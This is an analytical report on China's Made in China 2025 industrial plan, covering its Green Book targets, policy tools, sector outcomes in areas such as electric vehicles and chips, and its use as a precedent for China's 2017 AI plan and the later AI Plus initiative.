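# Made in China 2025 as a precedent for China's AI policy

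## What was Made in China 2025, and how was it meant to work?

Made in China 2025 (MIC2025) is a ten-year industrial policy plan, meaning a plan for government action to change which industries a country has and how well they compete. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued it in May 2015 to move Chinese manufacturing up the value chain in ten sectors. The ten years are now over, and analysts use the plan's record to judge China's state-backed drive in artificial intelligence, which has had its own national plan since 2017. These analysts include the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that reports to Congress every year. The record needs careful reading because two documents of different standing share the plan's name, and most of the famous numbers come from the less official one.

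### The problem and the plan

By 2015 China accounted for 26 percent of the world's manufacturing value added, according to *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025), a Rhodium Group study prepared for the US Chamber of Commerce. Yet Chinese chip suppliers earned only 1.9 percent of worldwide chip revenue in 2013. China had no large airliner of its own, and it still relied on firms such as Siemens and Philips for MRI machines and CT scanners. In *Made in China 2025* (2015), the State Council described the country's manufacturing as "large but not strong", citing weak innovation, dependence on foreign core technology, a lack of well-known brands and wasteful use of energy. It also expected a "two-way squeeze" from rich countries rebuilding their industry after the financial crisis and developing countries competing for the factories that China had relied on.

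Made in China 2025 drew partly on Germany's Industry 4.0 strategy, which applies information technology to production, chiefly by linking small and medium-sized firms into networks that can customise goods as easily as they mass-produce them. *Made in China Initiative 2025* (2025) explains that the Chinese effort was far broader because the quality and efficiency of Chinese producers varied so much. The German influence shows in the State Council's indicators. The share of key factory processes under computer control was to rise from 33 percent in 2015 to 64 percent in 2025, and pilot smart-manufacturing projects were to halve their operating costs, production times and defect rates.

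The ten sectors are:

- next-generation information technology, including chips
- high-end machine tools and robots
- aerospace equipment
- offshore engineering equipment and high-tech ships
- advanced rail equipment
- energy-saving and new energy vehicles
- electrical equipment
- agricultural machinery
- new materials
- biopharmaceuticals and high-performance medical devices

Artificial intelligence is not on the list.

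The State Council's full text sets out three steps. China should join the manufacturing powerhouses by 2025, reach the middle of their ranks by 2035, and be at the front by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists leadership in specific industries and the setting of global standards among the goals for 2035. For manufacturing as a whole, the 2025 goal was a fairly modest first step. The ambitions for the ten chosen sectors were higher, and a second document set them out in detail.

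### The State Council text and the Green Book

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology drafted the State Council text with other ministries and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, according to *《中国制造2025》解读*, an explainer on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. The text's table of indicators covers research spending, patents, productivity, broadband, energy and emissions, but not market shares. The targets that foreign readers remember appear in a later box. China should have an independently assured supply of 40 percent of its core basic components and key basic materials by 2020, and 70 percent by 2025. These parts and materials go into aircraft, telecoms equipment, trains and household appliances, and the State Council wanted to reduce the extent to which they were "controlled by others".

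Nearly everything more specific comes from an advisory committee that the plan called for, the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower. In October 2015 the committee published its *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025*, usually called the Green Book after the colour of its cover. Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, a staff paper for the USCC, count over 250 specific targets in the Green Book.

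According to the committee's preface to the Chinese original, work on the targets began in April 2015, before the State Council had issued the plan, and involved 48 academicians and more than 400 experts and company executives. The group for cars had 89 members, from the industry association, leading firms, universities and research institutes. To a large extent, each industry helped write its own targets. Blaugher and colleagues find that the drafters mostly started from market and technology forecasts, so in areas of existing strength, such as ships and high-speed rail, the targets follow the growth already under way. They suspect the drafters raised some of the other targets to fit the 70 percent goal.

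The status of these numbers is disputed. The committee called its work a consulting report for reference, and the industry ministry has maintained that the roadmap is purely scientific and not a statement of policy. Blaugher and colleagues treat the Green Book as "semi-official", citing its precise targets and its public endorsement by Ma Kai, then a vice premier. Bank lending is probably better evidence of the roadmap's status. Boullenois and colleagues report that major Chinese banks cite national plans, including the roadmap, as key guidance for their lending, which gives the targets practical force even if nobody is legally bound to meet them. The committee had hoped for this, and its preface invites financial institutions to support the firms that develop, make and use the listed products.

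Blaugher and colleagues sort the targets into three kinds. Localisation targets are goals for the share of a product or its components that is supplied domestically. For example, Chinese brands were to hold at least 70 percent of the home market for industrial robots by 2025. Global market share targets are goals for sales worldwide, and the committee expected Chinese-made mobile phones and other mobile terminals to take 45 percent of the world market by the same year. Technology development targets are goals for being able to make a particular product, such as a 280-seat, twin-aisle airliner that Chinese industry was to develop, build and deliver by 2025.

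The localisation targets are ambiguous. Boullenois and colleagues found that the roadmap used several measures: goods made in China by any company, goods designed and made by Chinese firms, and the Chinese share of the parts inside. One executive told them that companies had been "quietly told" that production in China could count, which would let a foreign-owned factory help to meet a self-sufficiency target. Some of the figures are projections rather than targets. The committee projected that local chip output would meet 49 percent of Chinese demand in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030, and later readers treated this projection as a goal.

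### The tools

Most of the plan's policy tools already existed before 2015. Boullenois and colleagues see their range and depth as new, along with the open aim of ending China's remaining dependence on foreign suppliers. A leading group under the State Council coordinated the work, local governments wrote their own versions, and by the end of 2018 there were 445 national policy documents. Blaugher and colleagues divide the tools into five groups.

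**Entry barriers** shift demand to Chinese firms by keeping foreign rivals out of the market or subjecting them to long delays. In medical devices, Chinese regulators put foreign firms through inspections and permit procedures that add costs and hold up new products, which gives domestic makers time to build market share. Barriers also push foreign firms to manufacture in China to keep their access, and their factories bring suppliers and trained engineers.

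The state finances firms through **subsidies and cheap credit**. Direct grants are the most visible form but apparently not the most important. Boullenois and colleagues calculate that average grants to listed companies rose by 80 percent between 2015 and 2023, more slowly than the economy, and that firms outside the ten sectors gained at least as much as firms inside them. Tax breaks for innovation grew far faster, by 28.8 percent a year between 2018 and 2022. Under the most generous, a firm that spends 100 yuan on research can deduct 200 yuan from its taxable income.

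Credit probably matters even more. State-controlled banks lend according to quantity targets and sector priorities, and a firm that can keep borrowing can run losses for years, build big plants and undercut competitors that have to make a profit. US Chamber of Commerce members surveyed by Boullenois and colleagues named easy credit among the main forms of support that had helped their Chinese competitors, though these companies had lost sales to those competitors and are hardly neutral. Total state support is large by any estimate. Blaugher and colleagues put China's industrial policy spending, including but not limited to MIC2025, at 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019, more than the country spent on defence.

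**Technology transfer** moves knowledge, classically through joint ventures. The model case, high-speed rail, predates Made in China 2025. Between 2004 and 2006 China invited Kawasaki, Bombardier, Alstom and Siemens to bid for contracts, on condition that they worked with Chinese train makers and shared their technology. The foreign firms got a share of an exceptional building programme, and their partners learned to make the trains. Boullenois and colleagues note that domestic manufacturers held about 85 percent of the Chinese market by 2009. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Several engineers from Siemens's medical imaging plant in China founded United Imaging, now the country's leading maker of medical imaging machines. Siemens claimed that they had stolen its intellectual property, but lost in the Chinese courts. Blaugher and colleagues also count cyber and corporate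 espionage as technology transfer.

**Government guidance funds** are state-backed funds that buy shares in companies in favoured industries. A government body puts in the first money and brings in other public and private investors. Unlike a loan, the investment carries no interest, and unlike a grant, it can pay the state back if the company does well. China first tried such funds in 2005, but they grew rapidly with MIC2025. By 2017 there were nearly 800 of them, worth a total of 2.2 trillion yuan.

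The largest is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which has invested in the chip industry since 2014. The 2015 Green Book recommended that state research programmes pay for the technology that all chip firms need, that the Big Fund pay for turning it into an industry, and that the government enlarge the fund or add a second and third phase as the industry grew. The fund then expanded much as recommended, and its third phase closed in May 2024 with $47.5 billion. That brought the total raised to over 683 billion yuan ($94 billion), according to Blaugher and colleagues. The fund helps new chipmakers pay for plants and equipment long before they can sell anything competitive, but it cannot supply the know-how.

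**State procurement** also shifts demand, through purchases by the government and the companies it controls. The state owns most big Chinese airlines. The C909, a Chinese regional jet, has a shorter range and burns more fuel than comparable aircraft, yet Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets since its deliveries began in 2015, and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has closed its Chinese plant. The State Council also promised incentives for buyers of the "first sets" of new Chinese equipment, to offset some of the risk of buying untested machines.

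### Electric vehicles: the tools in combination

Electric vehicles are the clearest case of how the tools were meant to work together. In 2014 China sold 75,000 new energy vehicles, a category that covers battery-electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell cars. The Green Book set a target of three million a year by 2025, with Chinese brands holding at least 80 percent of the home market and two Chinese manufacturers among the world's ten largest. The government had begun promoting the sector as early as 2007, partly because it hoped to leapfrog the American, German and Japanese firms that dominated petrol engines.

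Support started with carmakers, which received grants, cheap loans, and discounted land and electricity. Electric cars were still hard to sell because they were new and there were few charging points, so the government also offered buyers rebates, tax exemptions, trade-in payments and faster registration. Local governments subsidised charging stations and bought electric buses and taxis, which gave manufacturers orders before private drivers were ready to buy.

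A rule on batteries tied these measures together. According to Blaugher and colleagues, from 2015 to 2019 an electric vehicle qualified for subsidies only if its battery was made in China. A carmaker could still use a foreign battery, but its car then had to compete without the subsidy against cars that had it. The rule therefore brought orders to Chinese battery plants, which let them expand production and lower the cost of batteries, and cheaper batteries made the next generation of electric cars easier to sell. Meanwhile, tariffs held back imported electric cars, and local governments took stakes in the carmakers' suppliers. None of these measures is unusual on its own, and many countries subsidise electric cars, but the battery condition made a single consumer subsidy also act as a barrier to foreign battery makers and a subsidy to Chinese ones.

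### The tariffs and the vanishing name

Foreign alarm grew out of the Green Book more than the plan itself. The US Chamber of Commerce translated it in late 2015 and passed it to companies, governments and research institutes. According to the Chamber's *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy*, that translation was the basis for three critical reports: one in 2016 by the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, and two in 2017 by the European and American chambers of commerce. The explicit market shares worried trade experts most. Improving factories is an ordinary aim for a government, but appearing to plan for 45 percent of a world market also implies planning for competitors to lose share.

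In 2018 the Trump administration completed an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, and called Chinese trade policies, including MIC2025, "unreasonable and discriminatory". It then put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, explicitly citing industries the plan favoured. The United States also tightened its export controls and its screening of foreign investment, and the Biden administration largely continued this approach.

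Beijing responded by dropping the name. Officials began to play it down in 2018, along with terms such as "self-sufficiency rate". Boullenois and colleagues found that by 2019 MIC2025 was absent from policy lists and major speeches. Some observers concluded that China had abandoned the plan.

The evidence suggests that the policy continued after its name fell out of use in 2019. State investment through guidance funds was more than five times as high in 2020 as in 2015. In a 2020 speech, Xi Jinping called for a domestic production and supply system that could keep the economy running in extreme circumstances, which restated the old self-sufficiency goal in stronger language. The advisory committee issued new editions of the Green Book in 2017, 2019 and 2023. As Blaugher and colleagues note, it revised the targets for the ten sectors and added new fields such as construction machinery and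 display technology. The title of the 2023 edition no longer contains the words "Made in China 2025". The Big Fund raised its largest round in 2024. Some of this would surely have happened without the plan, since the Big Fund and the support for electric cars are both older than it is.

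## Did Made in China 2025 work, and why better in some sectors than others?

The deadlines for Made in China 2025's targets have passed, and several organisations have assessed the results. Their verdicts range from success in almost every sector to full success in only two, mainly because the organisations measured different things.

### Four scorecards

The South China Morning Post (2024), a Hong Kong newspaper owned by Alibaba Group, compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources and counted how many China had reached. Blaugher and colleagues, writing for the USCC, checked the main Green Book targets in each sector. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China (2025), in *Made in China 2025: The Cost of Technological Leadership*, used desk research and its members' experience to judge where China leads and where it still depends on others. Boullenois and colleagues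 at Rhodium Group assessed four outcomes broader than the individual targets.

| Scorecard | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South China Morning Post | Share of 260-plus goals reached by April 2024 | 86 percent |
| Blaugher and colleagues | Key targets for market share, localisation and technology | Most key targets met in about half the sectors |
| EU Chamber | Technological leadership and reliance on foreign suppliers | Leader in three sectors, still reliant in seven |
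| Boullenois and colleagues | Dependence on imports, dependence on foreign firms, global competitiveness, technological leadership | Strong on all four in two sectors |

The newspaper's percentage is the easiest to misread because a simple count gives every goal the same weight. Making 10,000 tonnes of graphene powder a year, which China managed by 2021, would count as much as delivering a 280-seat airliner, which was still at the design stage in late 2025.

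The USCC staff's "about half" depends on how one divides the sectors. They graded twelve groups instead of the State Council's ten sectors because they split machine tools from robots and aircraft from space equipment. Five of the twelve passed: new energy vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and drugs and medical devices. China met four of the five space targets they list but missed all seven for aviation, so aerospace would have failed if they had kept it as one sector.

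Three assessments disagree about how well high-speed rail did. Boullenois and colleagues count it as one of the two full successes, along with electrical power equipment. The EU Chamber lists ships, new energy vehicles and electrical equipment as the three leaders, and points out that Chinese trains still need imported bearings and screws. Blaugher and colleagues count rail as a miss because only 16 percent of sales came from abroad, against the Green Book's target of 40 percent. They think train makers were too busy at home to expand abroad, as China's own high-speed network more than doubled between 2015 and 2023, to almost 28,000 miles.

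The State Council's own table of indicators is the more official yardstick, though it gets less attention. The EU Chamber compared it with Chinese official data and found most of the industrial goals met or nearly met. By 2024, 64.9 percent of key factory processes were under computer control, against a goal of 64 percent. Larger manufacturers spent 1.71 percent of revenue on research in 2023, slightly above the 2025 goal. The environmental results were weaker. The reuse of solid industrial waste fell from 65 percent in 2015 to 57 percent in 2022, though the plan called for it to rise to 79 percent. Foreign companies also supplied much of the new automation. Chinese brands held about half of the home market for industrial robots in 2024, well short of the Green Book's goal of 70 percent.

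### Electric vehicles and chips

Electric vehicles succeeded by nearly every measure. Chinese manufacturers sold 3.5 million new energy vehicles in 2021, meeting the target of three million four years early. By 2024 Chinese brands held roughly 91 percent of the home market, against a target of 80 percent, according to Blaugher and colleagues. BYD, the largest of them, went from 69,222 vehicles in 2015 to almost 4.3 million in 2024. Exports followed, and Chinese brands' share of the EU electric car market rose from under 1 percent to 8 percent in four years. The main gap is in electronics, since Chinese carmakers still import most of their chips.

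Judged by its targets, Made in China 2025 looks like a clear failure in chips. Chinese production was supposed to meet about 50 percent of domestic demand in 2020, but it met 16.6 percent. Domestic suppliers of chipmaking equipment were also supposed to hold 50 percent of their home market by 2020, but in late 2024 they held 16 percent. The United States imposed its country-wide controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment only in October 2022, so they cannot explain a goal missed in 2020, though they have probably slowed China since. The goal itself was partly to blame. The semiconductor analysts Dan Kim and John VerWey wrote in 2019 that it needed "highly questionable assumptions" about how competitive Chinese chipmakers already were.

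The same industry grew very fast in capacity. China's share of world production capacity for foundational logic chips, the older generations at 28 nanometres and above that go into cars and appliances, rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. Its capacity in mature chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand. In early 2024 SMIC, a state-owned Chinese company, became the world's third-largest contract chipmaker by revenue, though with only 6 percent of the market. SMIC has also made a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei with older lithography machines, with a considerable loss of efficiency. China cannot build the extreme ultraviolet machines that leading chipmakers use, and many analysts put it at least two years behind the frontier. Blaugher and colleagues expected local manufacturers to supply about 30 percent of China's chips by the end of 2025, much more than in 2020 but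 still far below the target for 2020.

Some sectors also had much easier targets than others. Chinese companies already held over 95 percent of the home market for wind turbines in 2015, when the Green Book set a target of 80 percent for new energy equipment by 2025. Robot makers had to go from 18 percent to 70, and they missed the target even though they almost tripled their share.

### What the plan itself caused

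A sector's success under Made in China 2025 doesn't prove that the plan caused it. China built 5 percent of the world's ships by tonnage in 1999, 36 percent in 2015 and 53 percent in 2024, so its share grew by about two percentage points a year both before and after the plan. Wind turbines had even less room to improve. The plan is more likely to have made a difference in solar, where China had 47 percent of world manufacturing in 2015 and now has at least 80 percent at every stage of the supply chain.

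State support did help shipbuilding, but the support that mattered came before Made in China 2025. In a 2018 study summarised in *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the economist Myrto Kalouptsidi simulated China's shipbuilding industry without subsidies and found that it would have been half as large. Subsidies also lowered ship prices, but the gains were small compared with the subsidies' estimated cost of $4 billion. Later work that she co-wrote put the subsidies far higher, at $91 billion between 2006 and 2013.

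The best-known test of MIC2025 itself is Branstetter and Li's *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (2022). The government never published a list of the firms it supported, so they searched the annual reports of Chinese listed companies for the plan's name and treated manufacturers that mentioned it as beneficiaries, which gave them 718 firms in a sample of 1,657. Using data from 2011 to 2018, they compared how these firms changed after first mentioning the plan with how the others changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between firms and of shocks that hit all firms alike.

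The beneficiaries received roughly 20 percent more in innovation subsidies than they otherwise would have, but no more in total subsidies. Their research spending rose by about 0.45 percentage points of sales, against a baseline of 3.9 percent for the average firm. The paper's abstract reports little evidence of higher R&D spending, but its tables and conclusion show this increase. There was no statistically significant improvement in patents, profit margins, labour productivity or total factor productivity, which is the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour, capital and materials. Extending the data to 2021 did not change the main findings.

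The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI) summarizes the 2024 published version in *Has "Made in China 2025" Caused China's Manufacturing Firms to Be More Productive?*, which adds that the beneficiaries were already larger and more research-intensive before 2015. Officials seem to have picked firms that were doing well, so simply comparing supported with unsupported firms would overstate the plan's effect.

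The null result has a limited scope. Both groups received plenty of other state support, so the study measures what the plan added to Chinese industrial policy, not the effect of that policy as a whole. It covers only listed firms. If subsidised battery plants made batteries cheaper for every carmaker, the control group gained too, and the method would miss that benefit. Most importantly, Branstetter and Li did not test market share, the measure used in most of the Green Book's targets. A firm can use cheap credit to expand and take customers from foreign rivals without becoming more productive.

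Newer research suggests that credit was the channel, at least for small companies. *When Industrial Policy Meets Comparative Advantage* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller technology firms on a national exchange that it likens to NASDAQ. Firms in the targeted sectors got significantly more bank loans after 2015, but not more direct subsidies. The paper also measured how well each firm's mix of capital and labour matched what its region had in abundance. Normally, a match one standard deviation better went with about 9 percent more patent applications. In the targeted sectors this link vanished in 2015 and 2016, then the plan's effect faded. The finding concerns which firms innovated and does not show that innovation fell. *Impact of Made in China 2025 Industrial Strategy on Firms Green Innovation*, an Asian Development Bank Institute working paper, reached a more favourable result,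 finding that the plan significantly promoted green innovation.

There is little research on Made in China 2025, despite its fame. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026), in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages*, describe the systematic study of China's industrial policy as "still in its infancy". The plan probably redirected money and raised research effort, but there is not yet proof that it made firms better at what they do.

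### What it cost

Estimates of China's spending on industrial policy of all kinds run from 1.7 to 5 percent of GDP a year. *Industrial Policy in China*, an IMF working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), puts the cost at about 4 percent, counting cash subsidies, tax benefits, cheap credit and cheap land. Much of this is a transfer from the state to companies, not a loss to the economy. The loss comes from misallocated capital and labor, which the paper estimates lowers China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent. That estimate covers only misallocation, so any benefits from learning or more secure supplies would have to be weighed against it.

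Chips have been especially expensive. State-led investment since 2014 had passed $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the United States earmarked for chip production under its CHIPS and Science Act. The Big Fund's third round could bring the total close to $200 billion.

The costs are also visible in the sectors that did best. Blaugher and colleagues report that most Chinese electric vehicle and battery companies are unprofitable, because state support led them to build far more capacity than the market needs. In Chinese this is called *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so fierce that it destroys a whole industry's profits. Wind turbine makers have also had price wars. Among makers of computer-controlled machine tools, revenue fell by 5.2 percent and profit by 76.6 percent in 2024. Buyers in China and abroad gain from the low prices, but investors, banks and local governments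 bear the losses.

Local governments make the problem worse. According to the EU Chamber, they back a local company heavily, then spend unsustainable sums to keep it alive when overcapacity threatens it. *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to classify three million government documents from 2000 to 2022. Cities often copied each other's choice of industries, and firms in the cities that copied had lower revenue, profits and productivity, according to SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*. Boullenois and colleagues note that national productivity growth stagnated over the plan's decade, though industrial policy is surely only one of the reasons. Foreign tariffs and export controls also count against the plan. Branstetter and Li found few benefits and judged China's net gain "limited at best".

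### Why some sectors did better

Blaugher and colleagues offer four explanations for the uneven results and illustrate each with a success and a failure.

They first consider barriers to entry, arguing that China struggled where production needs both heavy upfront investment and knowledge built up over decades. They cite shipbuilding as a success, since years of subsidy let Chinese yards grow large and underprice their competitors, and aviation as a failure. COMAC, the state-owned aircraft maker, delivered its first C919 narrowbody in 2023, three years after the target date, and the Chinese engine meant for it is still in trials. But shipyards are expensive too, and Boullenois and colleagues list high capital intensity among the conditions under which Chinese companies advanced most. The two accounts are consistent only if lack of money was not what held China back. The Chinese state can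 pay for a shipyard or an aircraft factory, but it cannot easily buy experience in building commercial jet engines, which only three companies in the world make.

Access to foreign technology also differed between sectors. In high-speed rail, foreign manufacturers handed over their designs in return for contracts. China had no such leverage in advanced chips, because its export factories needed imported chips and Beijing was unwilling to block those imports to force a deal. Aviation fits this explanation less well. COMAC's suppliers include joint ventures with Western companies, such as the one with General Electric that provides the C919's avionics, but China still fell behind, so a joint venture evidently doesn't guarantee the transfer of the most valuable knowledge.

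The strength of foreign incumbents is perhaps the best supported of the four. No foreign company dominated electric cars when China began promoting them, and it subsidised both makers and buyers. In farm machinery, by contrast, foreign brands such as John Deere still account for around 80 percent of high-end sales in China, despite subsidies for buying Chinese machines, because farmers trust their reliability and repair networks. Cotton pickers provide something close to an experiment, because US restrictions on dealings with entities that exploit Uyghur forced labour in Xinjiang, the main cotton region, cut off access to foreign machines. Chinese cotton pickers now dominate the home market.

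The last explanation is that China is better at improving manufacturing than at basic research. Chinese manufacturers of solar panels and wind turbines took technology developed abroad and became the cheapest at making it. China did worse in new materials, which depend more on discovery. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because the staff's own table marks both materials targets as "unclear", and the Chinese-made share of the country's carbon fibre rose from 12.5 percent in 2015 to over 60 percent in 2023.

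All four explanations were proposed after the results were known, and with a dozen sectors to choose from, it is easy to find a pair that fits each one. Electric vehicles had nearly every factor in their favour and advanced chips had nearly every factor against them, so neither case can show which factor matters. Mixed cases are more informative. New drugs depend on basic research, closely held patents and strong foreign incumbents, so someone applying these explanations in 2015 would have predicted failure. Yet the goal was to bring 20 to 30 innovative drugs into commercial production by 2025, and Chinese regulators approved 26 in 2022 alone. However, Boullenois and colleagues still find China highly dependent on foreign companies for biomedicine drugs. Faster approval procedures from 2015 also helped, and none of the four explanations includes them.

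Medical devices fell short of their targets even though they had regulatory barriers against foreign firms, financial support for domestic ones and a state-run health system as the main customer, much the same combination that worked for electric cars. Hospitals were supposed to buy 70 percent of their high-value devices from domestic producers, but the share in 2024 was 52 percent for life-support equipment and 26 percent for medical imaging. China also missed the target for components, and foreign companies remain the only suppliers of many high-end X-ray parts. The USCC staff grade devices together with drugs and pass the sector as a whole, which makes the failure easy to overlook.

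The EU Chamber attributes the foreign firms' staying power to reputation, which takes decades to build when patients' safety is at stake. The trend gives some support to this incumbency explanation, since the share of CT scanners that came from GE, Philips and Siemens fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 63 percent in 2022. Chinese producers may just need more time. But the explanations become very hard to disprove if every missed target can count as a delayed success.

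## Is China's AI plan built on the same model?

China organised its 2017 AI plan much like Made in China 2025 and used many of the same tools. But the plan set different kinds of targets and was noticeably more open to foreign technology. AI policy has since moved closer to the Made in China 2025 model, particularly on chips. Observers disagree about how much of this shift Beijing originally intended and how much is a reaction to American export controls.

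### What the 2017 plan set out

The State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017 (English text in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). The plan opens with a diagnosis much like the "large but not strong" of Made in China 2025. The State Council said that China already ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in voice and visual recognition, but that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

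The plan has three deadlines, each with a general goal and two figures for the size of the industry.

| Deadline | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

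The core targets imply growth of about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year after that. These are high rates, but China could reach them without overtaking any other country, because the targets measure the size of its own industry, not its global rank. The targets also leave a lot of room to decide what counts as "related". DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, a later review of the plan, suggests that even the drafters might call their targets for specific years "educated guesses".

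The State Council gave the leading role to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which runs an implementation office with 15 other agencies. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay for DigiChina, describes the ministry as fairly small but in control of most of the central government's research money. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency, can hand out grants quickly. The office also includes three military organisations.

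Cities and provinces then wrote their own versions. Shanghai signed an agreement with 15 AI organisations to build a cluster, and a development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year for talent and innovation. Some of these efforts had little substance. Beijing, for example, announced a large AI park in an outlying district, apparently without major resources behind it.

The science ministry also chose four companies as the first members of an AI "national team". Baidu took driverless cars, Alibaba systems for running cities, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek voice recognition. According to New America, the companies had already begun this work, and officials seemed keen to take credit for it.

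### How it compares with the 2015 plan

Made in China 2025 covered ten branches of manufacturing, while the AI plan covers a single technology and nearly everything the state hoped to do with it, from factories and hospitals to courts, policing and national defence. The AI plan also sets deadlines for regulation, with the first ethical norms due by 2020 and initial laws by 2025.

The plans overlap, however. Artificial intelligence was not among the ten sectors in Made in China 2025, but in early 2018 New America wrote that the plan "now has a major AI focus", meaning smart manufacturing. Blaugher and colleagues explain that many of the policies supporting Made in China 2025 followed the Innovation-Driven Development Strategy of 2016, which favoured general-purpose technologies with benefits across the economy, and the State Council cites the same strategy in the AI plan. Some of the resemblance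 therefore probably comes from this common framework rather than from copying the 2015 plan.

The two plans differ most in their targets. The AI plan has no counterpart to the Green Book's localisation and market share figures, so foreign governments had fewer numbers to object to and evaluators have fewer to check. But the sequence of documents was similar. In December 2017 the industry ministry, which had drafted Made in China 2025, followed the State Council's general AI plan with more detailed guidelines for 2018 to 2020. The AI plan also had an advisory committee with many academicians. It had 27 members, five of them from private technology companies, compared with the Green Book's roughly 400 experts and executives.

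The AI plan shared many tools with the 2015 plan, including tax deductions for research, state research programmes, and public money meant to attract private investors. The State Council wanted funding to be "guided" by the government and "dominated" by the market. It also added one tool suited to AI, opening public data to companies. The AI plan had no equivalent of the battery rule that had shut foreign suppliers out of electric car subsidies.

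The order of events was also different. China began promoting electric cars when there was hardly a market for them, whereas its internet companies had invested heavily in AI well before the AI plan existed. New America concluded that the government had so far been "riding a wave of private sector development". It also pointed to earlier national pushes on big data and the internet of things, which appeared to have petered out.

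On paper, the AI plan was open to foreign technology. The State Council made open-source sharing one of the plan's four principles. It encouraged foreign companies to set up AI research centres in China and promised to help Chinese firms buy companies and open laboratories abroad. China could still have intended to replace foreign suppliers later, since its high-speed rail programme also began by inviting foreign firms in. But unlike Made in China 2025, the AI plan set no explicit percentage for domestic supply of core components and materials.

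The position on chips has hardened since then. An article in American Affairs, a US policy journal, rejects the common view that China "has always aggressively pursued self-reliance", at least for semiconductors. It attributes the current effort to replace Nvidia, AMD and Intel more to competition with the United States over AI than to a long-standing pursuit of self-reliance. On that reading, American policy helped make Chinese AI policy look like Made in China 2025. This can only be part of the explanation, because the Green Book's ambitions for domestic chips predate the 2022 export controls by seven years.

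### From the 2017 plan to AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, an initiative to spread AI through the economy and public services. Its headline targets are for new intelligent devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the USCC, Luong (2026) traces this emphasis on adoption to the 2017 plan, which encouraged the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, transport and public administration. Luong argues that AI Plus has made adoption the "central organizing principle" of Chinese AI policy.

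Unlike a localisation target, an adoption target counts users, so on its face a factory running a foreign model would count as much as one running a Chinese model. In practice, Luong describes a policy that combines the two aims, designed to spread AI as widely as possible while keeping dependence on foreign technology low. Open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, serve both aims because firms can adapt them without paying a foreign supplier. Luong leaves open whether China chose this route or had to take it because it was short of computing power.

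China's AI policy tools have become more like those of Made in China 2025. Luong makes the comparison in general terms, writing that governments support both supply and demand in AI, "as with other sectors targeted by industrial policies". On the supply side, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, for data centres that often run on Chinese chips. On the demand side, the state subsidises the use of models that are already cheap. Electric car producers and buyers both received help as well. The support for AI has some of the same side effects, with data centres in those regions using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity in 2025.

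The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues in this direction. Its draft kept the support for open-source development, and the final plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to strengthen technological self-reliance. The aim is to have Chinese suppliers at every level, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called this a "full-stack approach" (Chan (2026)). He added that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at essentially any mental task. This brings their policy closer to ordinary industrial policy than talk of an AI race would suggest.

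China's wider industrial policy has also changed. Rhodium Group's 2026 report for the US Chamber of Commerce describes a move away from sector-specific policy, according to index.vn's *US Chamber of Commerce warns that China's expanding industrial policy could deepen global supply chain risks*. State intervention is accelerating in services and advanced technologies as well as in manufacturing, and the Chamber warns of a "new phase of global impact" in which China also uses export controls to protect its place in supply chains. AI Plus fits this description better than it fits the ten-sector plan of 2015, so comparing AI policy only with the original Made in China 2025 overlooks Beijing's later revisions to that model.

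### What the Commission has actually argued

Congress created the USCC in October 2000 to report on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and to recommend laws and other action. This mandate is bound to make it pay more attention to threats than to benefits.

The Commission has long grouped AI with the Made in China 2025 industries. Its 2017 annual report had a chapter on computing, robotics and biotechnology, and in June 2019 it held a hearing on AI, new materials and new energy. Grouping AI with these fields suggests that they are alike but gives no reason to think so. The 2024 annual report discussed artificial general intelligence, which involves a very different way of thinking about the competition.

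The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists a February 2025 hearing titled "Made in China 2025—Who is Winning?" A staff scorecard by Blaugher and colleagues followed in November, with a disclaimer that it did not necessarily represent the Commission's views. The scorecard directly connects Made in China 2025 to AI once, where the staff explain that China's drive for leading-edge chips has become more urgent because AI depends on compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models.

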